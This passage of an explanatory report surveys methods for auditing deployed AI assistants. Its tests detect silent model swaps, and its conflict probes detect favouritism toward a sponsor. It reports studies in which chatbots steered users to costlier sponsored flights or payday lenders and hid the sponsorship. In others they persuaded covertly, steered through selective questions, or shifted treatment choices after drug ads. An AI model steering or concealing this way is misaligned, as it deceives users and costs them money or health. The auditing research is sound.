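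MMD = (average within the original) + (average within the service) − 2 × (average between them).

If the service and the original system are the same, the service's answers resemble the original's answers as much, on average, as the original's answers resemble each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then zero, apart from random variation.

The insurer's assistant is a simple example if each answer is a single word, "house" or "rival". If 30% of the old answers are "house", two old answers match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If 45% of the new answers are "house", two new answers match with probability 0.505, and an old and a new answer match with probability 0.52. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.045. To find out whether 0.045 is more than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the old and new answers together and recalculate the MMD many times, as in any permutation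 test.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, by storing the weights less precisely (quantization) or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text as machine-written. They asked the models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, though power was much lower for the mildest kind of quantization. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from continuations of Wikipedia articles, with a power above 50% after one pass through the training data. So if the insurer fine-tuned its model on sales transcripts, the effect might show up in answers unrelated to sales.

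The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one company) from nine companies in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and half precision, because running a model at half precision is a common and accepted saving. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's, whose version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the work before publication. Each audit cost less than $1.

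Anyone with enough computing power can run Meta's public weights to produce reference answers, so the comparison needed no archive. An investigator of the insurer has no such reference, because the original system combines a particular model with the insurer's prompt, documents and tools. The same test would work on archived answers if the group had saved several answers to each question.

### Ranking each answer against a local copy

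Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduce the number of requests to one per prompt. They also want the prompts to look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest company that recognised a test could send it to the genuine model.

A tester can collect one answer from the service to each of 100 real user prompts, and 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the original model. The tester scores each answer by averaging the logarithm of each token's rank in the original model's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The tester then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, every position is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, should spread evenly. An uneven spread, such as a cluster of service answers at the end with the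 least likely tokens, suggests a different system.

The researchers varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden system prompt designed to remove the model's safety limits, and between 0.39 and 0.64 when the model was compressed to 4 bits per weight. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was about 0.05, no better than the false-positive rate. The hidden-prompt result is encouraging for anyone investigating a deployer, but those prompts were drastic. An instruction to mention the house policy first would probably change the text much less.

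The ranking method was also less sensitive to trivial differences than Gao and colleagues' test. That test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

Honest companies also differ in the temperatures and other settings they choose, and a test that tolerates these differences can lose nearly all its power. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, sets the alarm threshold so that none of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would trigger it more than about 5% of the time. With that threshold and 200 requests, adapted versions of the MMD and ranking tests had zero power to detect a company that sent 10% of its traffic to another model. The paper's own method first estimates the temperature that best fits the whole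 set of answers, then counts the answers that still look unusual. Its power in the four main comparisons ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. However, the legitimate configurations include one with an added system prompt, so the method would be a poor choice for investigating the insurer.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Some services return token probabilities as well as text. These probabilities are far more informative than the token alone, because they can change slightly even when the output token stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

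These numbers vary a little from request to request, again because of server load and differences in hardware. The researchers therefore collect several replies from each period, average each token's log probability, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test then gives a p-value for that difference. In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example conversation. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes to the model.

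They monitored 189 endpoints from 10 companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints. To count as a suspected change, a shift in the live data had to exceed the endpoint's recent average by at least 12 standard deviations (a measure of its usual variation) and also be large in absolute terms. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

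In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These replies make it more plausible that the alarms were real, but they don't confirm any of them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many changes the method missed.

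At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks with this method would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned the probabilities it needs. An insurer's chat window would almost certainly not show them. The insurer or its supplier could use the method internally, which would help if the concern were an accidental change or one made by a rogue employee.

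### Questions on a knife edge

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that gets close to this sensitivity from text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most likely next token.

The software converts the scores z into probabilities with a formula that includes the temperature τ:

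pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

If two tokens both score 10, each comes out half the time at any temperature above zero. If a tiny change to the model then raises one score to 10.01, the split at temperature 1 becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, and a tester would need a very large sample to notice. At temperature 0.001, dividing the scores by the temperature magnifies the difference a thousandfold, so the leading token comes out more than 99.99% of the time, and a handful of requests would reveal the change. If one token had started well ahead, the same change would have had no visible effect, because that token would have come out every time before and after.

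The researchers prove that this holds generally for small changes to a model's weights. For a given sample size and false-positive rate, the power of the best possible test depends on one signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = hᵀJᵀΣJh ÷ τ².

Here h is the direction in which the weights changed, J describes how strongly the scores respond to changes in the weights, and Σ describes how the probability is spread over the tokens. As the temperature τ approaches zero, dividing by τ² pushes the ratio up. If a single token has the highest score, all the probability gathers on it and Σ shrinks faster than τ², so the ratio falls to zero and the change becomes undetectable. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, Σ does not vanish, and for almost every direction of change the ratio grows without limit. The researchers call this sharp difference a phase transition.

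Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to variation between identical requests. B3IT finds ties by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping any prompt whose replies differ. It then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and sends each prompt three times at every later check. In laboratory tests, hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices cost $2.20 a year. The closest rival that used only text cost $67 a year and was slightly less accurate.

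The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 companies. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each. Using more prompts, and a more demanding procedure for models that write out their reasoning before answering, raised this to 78%. Separately, they had monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set for 23 days. Three replies to an evenly split prompt will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so they averaged the results over the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, of which they found eight. One matched a change listed in Together AI's public change log, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

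Border inputs for one model are almost useless for another, so a tester has to find them while the old system is still running. The tester also needs to control the temperature and see the first token the model produces, and a customer using the insurer's website could probably do neither.

### Checking every day

A consumer group monitoring the assistant would probably repeat its test, perhaps every day, and stop when it got a significant result. This creates the same problem as using 20 probes, because each test at a threshold of 0.05 is another chance for a false positive, and a group that keeps testing will eventually get one.

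E-values avoid this problem. An e-value measures evidence of a change and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, like the payout of a fair one-dollar bet. Suppose the group starts with $1 and bets on each new answer that the assistant's house rate has risen from 30% to 45%. A house recommendation multiplies its money by 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.55 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.79. If the rate is still 30%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and the group has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. It can therefore check after every answer and raise an alarm at $20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the general rule, known as Ville's inequality, that an alarm at 1/α has a false-positive rate of at most α.

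After 100 answers with 45 house recommendations, the group would have about $146, which is well above $20 but below the $400 it would need on a single probe if it ran 20 such bets with a Bonferroni correction. The bet also treats the old rate of 30% as exact, although it is only an estimate from 100 archived answers. If the true old rate was 38%, the group's money would tend to grow even though the system had not changed. A real monitoring system needs to allow for this uncertainty.

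Leshin, Shah and colleagues built such a system, Stability Monitor, and describe it in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). It sends 800 short requests to an endpoint, turns the replies into lists of numbers, and keeps them as a baseline. Every few hours it collects a new set, compares it with the baseline using a permutation test, and combines the evidence so far using e-values. When the evidence crosses a threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the latest set the new baseline.

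In controlled tests, the monitor detected a different model, a newer version, quantization and different serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks, or about 18 hours, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a general trade-off between false alarms and delay. An 18-hour delay would matter little to the consumer group, because a change that favours the insurer's policies would probably last for months.

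### What each method needs

Most of these methods suit a company that rents a model directly better than they suit a customer with a chat window.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | Must the baseline predate the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting recommendations | Answers to fixed probes | Depends on the product | Yes |
| Stored choices from short lists | Short text replies | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Yes, unless a trusted source still serves the original |
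| Model Equality Testing | Several full answers per prompt | Under $1 per audit | No, if the original's weights are public; otherwise yes |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt and a local copy of the original | 100 requests, plus 10,000 local answers | No, but only for models with public weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Yes |
| B3IT | First token of each reply and control of the temperature | $2.20 a year, hourly | Yes |
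| Stability Monitor | Short text replies | 800 requests per check | Yes |

Three of these methods can work without an earlier baseline, but only if someone else has kept the original model available, which is unlikely for the insurer's assistant. The consumer group would therefore have to use its saved answers, either by counting recommendations or by comparing the full texts.

### Sensitive to everything

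In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, a company that hosts other developers' models. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, since the outputs had changed, but nobody had altered what the model was for. One of the 37 changes detected by log-probability tracking was probably just as harmless. The tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens.

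Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability tracking can't distinguish a change of infrastructure from a change of model. They argue that companies should disclose both, because either can make research impossible to reproduce. That is reasonable for researchers and programmers, but an investigator of purpose drift needs to tell the two kinds of change apart. Making the test more sensitive doesn't help, because it mostly adds alarms about ever smaller numerical differences.

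The size of a statistical difference also does not show how much it matters. When Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, the distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy. The connection could be even weaker for the insurer's assistant, because a change of objective may alter only one name in an answer. A test that compares wording would probably measure a larger difference from a new chip than from that change.

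## How can answers show whose interests a system serves?

To find out whether the insurer's assistant now works for the insurer, a consumer group needs conflict probes, which are questions that the insurer and the customer would want answered differently. A test of ability isn't enough. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that telling a chatbot to work advertisements into its answers lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. The insurer's sales figures wouldn't help much either. *TourMart* (2026), which covers travel assistants that earn commission, notes that bookings rise both when an assistant finds a traveller a better match and when it steers them towards a poor match with a high commission.

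### Conflict probes and their controls

In a simple conflict probe, a customer pastes two car-insurance quotes into an insurer's chat and asks which one to buy. The cover is the same, but the insurer's own policy costs $300 more than a rival's. So the customer should buy the rival's policy, while the insurer would rather sell its own.

Real policies are seldom identical, so the tester has to check that the assistant is responding to the brand and not to some detail of the cover. The usual control is to send the same two quotes again with the insurers' names swapped. If only one quote includes roadside assistance and the assistant recommends it under either name, the roadside assistance is probably the reason. If the assistant instead recommends whichever quote carries the house name, the name is making the difference. The tester should also swap the order of the quotes, because a model may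 favour whichever comes first.

It also helps to vary the price of the house policy. An assistant that picks it only when prices are equal is using the brand to break ties, which costs customers nothing. But if the assistant still picks the house policy when it costs $300 more, customers who buy it pay extra because of that preference.

Some questions should involve no conflict between the insurer's interests and the customer's. In one, the insurer's own policy is the cheaper of the two, so both parties want the same answer. In another, the customer is choosing between two rivals' policies and the insurer has no stake. If the assistant has begun to recommend the more expensive policy in these cases too, it has probably become worse at comparing prices in general, rather than begun to favour the insurer.

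The group should write the prices into all of these questions, so that a later change in live quotes can't affect the answers.

### What the house name is worth

Suppose the group asked these questions a year ago, using each pair of quotes equally often with each arrangement of the names. It saved the answers and now repeats the test. The figures are the shares of answers that recommend the house policy.

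| | Same price | House policy costs $300 more |
|---|---|---|
| Archived answers | 50% | 5% |
| New answers | 68% | 31% |

A logit model, which economists often use for choices between options, can turn these shares into dollars. It assumes that the probability P of choosing the house policy depends on the pull of the house name, a, and on the extra price in dollars, d, which carries a weight b:

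P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − b × d))).

Rearranging this gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a − b × d.

In the archived answers, ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0 at equal price, so a = 0 and the name had no effect. When the price was $300 higher, ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −2.94, so b ≈ 2.94 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.0098 per dollar.

For the new answers at equal price, a = ln(0.68 ÷ 0.32) ≈ 0.754. At $300 more, the log-odds are ln(0.31 ÷ 0.69) ≈ −0.800, so b ≈ (0.754 + 0.800) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.0052.

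The name's value in dollars is the extra price, d, at which the assistant is equally likely to choose either policy. At that price, the name's effect equals the effect of the added cost, so a = b × d, or d = a ÷ b. A year ago the value was zero. It is now 0.754 ÷ 0.00518, or about $146 of the customer's money.

The weight on price has also fallen by nearly half. Either price now matters less to the assistant's choices, or the choices have become more random, which pulls every percentage towards 50. More randomness alone would have left the equal-price figure at 50%, so it can't explain the whole change. The name alone can't explain it either, because with the old weight on price, a pull of 0.754 would have produced about 10% at $300 more, well below 31%. The questions about two rivals would show whether price has lost influence everywhere or only when the house policy is on offer.

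With two prices and two unknowns, the formula fits any pair of percentages perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. A third price would test it. At $150 more, the formula predicts 19% for the old assistant and 49% for the new one. If the new assistant's figure were 66% instead, it might be ignoring price differences below some threshold, and $146 would be the wrong summary.

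### A loyal assistant with the same figures

It would be natural to conclude that the assistant now gives up $146 of the customer's money to make a sale. But perhaps its supplier installed a newer model that had picked up, from reviews in its training data, that this insurer pays valid claims more reliably than its competitors do. Take a customer with a 10% chance of making a $14,600 claim, and suppose the insurer is 10 percentage points more likely to pay it. The house policy is then worth

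0.10 × $14,600 × 0.10 = $146

more to that customer. An assistant that worked only for customers, and had this information, would have a = b × 146. Given the same weight on price, it would recommend the house policy 68% of the time at equal price and 31% of the time at $300 more. A million further answers to the same probes would measure those percentages more precisely without favouring either explanation.

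Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and has to find a pair for which

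p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward, because a planner can produce π regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but the proof does not depend on the agent being human.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour, as scientists usually would, does not reveal its goals. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the agent has no preferences and produces its behaviour mechanically. Another is that the agent is flawless and its only goal is to do exactly what it does. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same complexity, which reverses both the reward and the planner. For example, an assistant that competently sells house policies behaves exactly like one that wants to keep customers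 away from them and always picks the wrong means.

That second assistant is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how such systems work, because the answers alone are consistent with it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. Their result holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so extra probes can help only when combined with such an assumption.

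### Probes that narrow the alternatives

If the insurer's assistant generally uses relevant facts in the customer's message, which is a modest assumption, the group can write probes on which the two explanations lead to different answers.

| Added probe | If the assistant trusts the insurer's claims record | If it favours selling house policies |
|---|---|---|
| The message says that a regulator found both insurers pay 98% of valid claims | The $146 falls towards zero | It stays near $146 |
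| The likely claim is half as large | It falls to about $73 | It stays near $146 |
| Both insurers are invented, and the message says that one belongs to the company running the website | Neither has a record to trust, so there is little preference | The preference attaches to the company's brand |
| The customer asks which insurer pays claims more reliably, and isn't buying anything | The house insurer comes out ahead | Either could |

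The last of these is the weakest, since an instruction to promote the insurer could affect that answer too. The first rules out only one rival explanation. If the $146 remains after it, the assistant might still be crediting the insurer with faster service or a better app, and the group would have to state those facts too. After several such rounds, it becomes hard to argue that the assistant simply knows something good about the insurer.

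The two explanations can also overlap. The insurer might add documents to the retrieval store that praise its own claims record. The assistant would then recommend what looks best for the customer based on what it can read, and would stop favouring the insurer once the message supplied better information. The group might report that the objective hadn't changed, although the insurer had caused the preference by controlling what the assistant could read. A tester should therefore also keep the answers to the plain probes, because they are closer to what customers receive.

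### Instructions that favour a sponsor

Researchers who write a system's instructions themselves know what has changed and can measure how far the answers change with it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that each model prioritise airlines whose tickets earned the company a commission. The user then had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that, as with exchanging the names, an airline's reputation can't account for the results.

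Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference, but the customer's apparent wealth did. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor, so a tester who always plays the same customer could badly misjudge the average.

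Wu and colleagues also fitted a logit model, with terms for the interests of both parties:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂) ÷ w + γ × r × c₂).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the insurer calculation, c₁ and c₂ are the prices of the cheaper and the sponsored flight, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. A large β means the model responds to the customer's loss, and a large γ means it responds to the company's gain. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but their response to the commission was much less consistent. "Favour these airlines, unless the customer can't afford it" therefore describes their behaviour better than "Maximise the company's revenue". A tester could only learn this by varying both the customer's loss and the commission.

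In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. On average, the models did not disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of the answers that mentioned the alternative. Fact-checking would not have revealed a problem, because the researchers detected no false statements about either flight.

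They also tried replacing the suggestion with an instruction to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models' recommendations shifted in the intended direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend sponsored flights in almost every condition, often doing so more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended them much less often whichever party the instruction named.

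### The twelve-model replication

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed this rate by at most 5 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. When a user in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

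The first attempt at the replication had produced quite different numbers because of three software faults. The classifier had a limit of 64 tokens, which some versions of it used up on hidden reasoning before giving a verdict, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. Several of the tested models put their answers in a field that the program didn't read, so it recorded them as blank. The classifier also read the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user, which made the rate of concealed sponsorship look like 3%, against roughly 96% in the original study. The published description of the method would not have prevented any of these mistakes. If a consumer group rewrote its scoring software between two tests, a similar fault could easily be mistaken for a change in the system's objective.

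Maier and colleagues report a base tendency of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the original 0.86, but the two numbers are probably on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds, which corresponds to a rate of about 69%, while Wu and colleagues describe their figures as base recommendation rates, and all of them lie between 0 and 1. The closeness of the two numbers is therefore little evidence that the results agree. The pattern of strong sensitivity to wealth and weak sensitivity to commission is better evidence that the original result holds up.

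Maier and colleagues then looked for something users could do. Asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the public models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. The paper's title attributes this drop to the table, but the request also tells the model which flight to pick. With a request to act as an independent travel adviser, which leaves the choice open, the public models still made sponsored recommendations 20.1% of the time.

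A careful tester would tend to ask for a neutral comparison, and might get one even from an assistant that steers everybody else. Conflict probes should therefore be worded like questions from ordinary customers, most of whom ask which policy to buy.

### How the assistant describes each option

Experiments with language models alone can't show whether people follow the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants each choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five chatbots. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. The last column shows what share of the books each participant named were actually sponsored, averaged across participants, with those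 who noticed nothing counted as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

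About 20% would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Moving from search to chat made little difference to the share who chose one, but adding the instruction to persuade more than doubled it. In all five groups, between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead, so those persuaded to choose a sponsored book weren't noticeably less attached to their choice. An insurer's customers might be just as content, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

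The chatbots' wording showed much more clearly that they were promoting the sponsored book. When told to persuade, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and used superlatives or emotional language for it far more often. They added caveats to the other books 55 percentage points more often and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. With neutral instructions, the measured differences in language were close to zero. The chatbots rarely fabricated information.

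Criticising the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. Conversations with more caveats about the other books were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the chatbots chose their own tactics, so the link may not be causal. When told to hide their intent, the chatbots largely stopped giving flat descriptions, and the gap in those descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. The gap in caveats fell only from 55 to 38. If an insurer had asked a chatbot to hide its intent, counting caveats would therefore be more useful than counting flat descriptions.

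The consumer group can test for favouritism with the name-swapped probes it already has. These present the same policy sometimes as the house policy and sometimes as a rival's, so on average the assistant should describe it at the same length and with the same warnings under either name. A persistent difference would be evidence of favouritism even if the final recommendation were still correct. The archive would have to contain the full answers, because a tally of recommendations would not show these differences.

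### Steering by asking the right question

An assistant can also favour a product through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones that have the same battery life, the second pair being more comfortable. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the customer truthfully answers comfort, and the assistant recommends the second pair. It never asks about the first pair's main strength. For a simulated customer who cared most about that strength, the first pair scored 0.760 on Li's satisfaction scale and the second 0.525. For another who cared most about comfort, the second pair scored 0.801 and the first 0.530. The two conversations are word for word the same, so the transcript can't show which customer got the wrong recommendation.

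Li then tested 40 cases, swapping which of the two products was sponsored. One model questioned a simulated customer, and a separate model made the final recommendation without knowing who the sponsor was. The second model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time when the questions were neutral. The rate was also 40% when the questioning model was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should stay helpful. It was 70% when the questioning model was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, and this left the customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A model that graded 20 of these conversations found every recommendation consistent with what the customer had said.

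The cases are artificial, and the harmful result needed an explicit instruction, so they show only that this kind of steering is possible. Still, a probe that supplies every fact in its first message would miss it. The group would need some longer conversations in which the tester plays a customer with priorities set in advance, answers only what the assistant asks, and then scores the recommendation against those priorities.

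### Recovering a companion chatbot's reward

Some researchers try to work backwards from real conversations instead of writing probes. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, software observes behaviour and estimates the reward function that would best explain it. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, applied this to about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and a chatbot running GPT-4.1. Another model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The method assumes that a reply a in state s becomes more likely as its long-run value Q rises:

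π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)).

If a reply had no effect on what came next, Q would be the immediate reward, and with two possible replies the exponential rule would be the logit model from the insurer example. The rule is also an assumption about the planner, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

GPT-4.1 tended to offer distressed users advice, Replika tended to ask them questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its users talk to many different characters. The GPT-4.1 data covered conversations with 110 people over four weeks. The probability that GPT-4.1 asked a user in internal distress a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that set limits, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by almost 4 points a week, and very little of that rise was pushback.

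Chu and colleagues recover what they call the effective reward, the reward that best accounts for what users experience. They state that it isn't the company's training objective and can't explain why the system behaves as it does. The chatbot may ask fewer questions to protect users from dependence, to reduce the company's legal exposure, or because it accumulates memory of earlier sessions. The data can't distinguish these explanations because the conversations contain no cases designed to set the user's interests against the company's. Simple counts of how often each reply followed each state predicted new conversations about as well overall as the fitted model, although the model did better in rare, sensitive situations. The counts would probably be enough for a consumer group with fixed probes.

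The four-week change also isn't evidence that anyone altered the system, because it developed over repeated conversations with the same users. A new user might have met the original behaviour. If an archive mixes new and returning users, someone reading it could mistake this kind of change for an alteration to the system.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand (OpenAI, 2026). eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* reported that adults on the free and cheapest paid plans would see ads, while more expensive plans would stay ad-free. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by August a marketing firm had sent 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries.

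OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found a similar separation in Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, where the whole conversation can determine which ad appears. These statements describe how the systems are designed, and an outsider can't confirm them by looking at the page.

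*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment from Mount Sinai's medical school in New York. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose treatments for 33 clinical cases, each presented both alone and after a clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. In a subset of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad. The choice usually moved between medically acceptable drugs, so a doctor checking each answer for errors would have found little to object to.

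*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, reports that the ad described the drug without asking the model to recommend it. The summary lists an effect of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, with no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. Promotional text in a retrieved document could plausibly influence the insurer's assistant in the same way, even if nobody had changed its system prompt. But the researchers placed the ad directly in the model's input, so the result doesn't apply to ChatGPT if its model never receives the ads shown beneath its answers.

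Studies of the live product have mostly examined who sees ads, rather than whether the answers have changed. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an audit with 91 simulated accounts, which found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also examines who sees them. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, did look for changes in the answers. Its *chatgpt changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* analyses 206,412 saved ChatGPT responses about 43 brands and finds that the pattern of mentions shifted from December 1, 2025, before OpenAI announced its advertising plans on January 16. The archive is useful, but a routine model update or the Christmas shopping season could also have changed which brands came up.

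No published study appears to have tested whether carrying ads has changed what ChatGPT recommends. Simply comparing free answers with answers from paid plans without ads would prove little, because the plans may run different models. A better test would compare how much each set of answers changed after ads launched, using conflict probes that pit advertisers against companies that don't advertise. Researchers could still collect the pre-launch answers in countries that don't yet have ads.

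## What changes can a fixed set of questions miss?

If the consumer group repeats its conflict probes after a year, the insurer's assistant may recommend the house policy as often as before. The assistant may be unchanged, the test may be too small to detect the change, or the change may affect customers, topics or settings that the probes don't cover. Kaplan, of Stanford University, studied this problem by changing two language models by known amounts and checking how much of the change a fixed set of questions could detect.

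### Models trained on known amounts of bad advice

Kaplan wrote 30 basic questions, called stems, about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 stems test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each stem has six paraphrases, which makes 180 probes per subject. A further 35 questions are harmful requests that a model should refuse. Kaplan put all the questions to Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, and to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. A separate language model labelled each answer as aligned (declining the extra resources, for example) or not.

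To create drift, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. One copy of each model saw only correct answers. In the other copies' training data, a known share of the answers, from 1% to 100%, was subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so comparing a copy with the all-correct one separates the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning in general. This mattered because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. None of the training data was about self-interest, but earlier research had found that the effects of narrow harmful training can spread to unrelated behaviour.

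Every copy answered every probe twice. The true difference between two runs of the same copy is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 comparisons on self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance.

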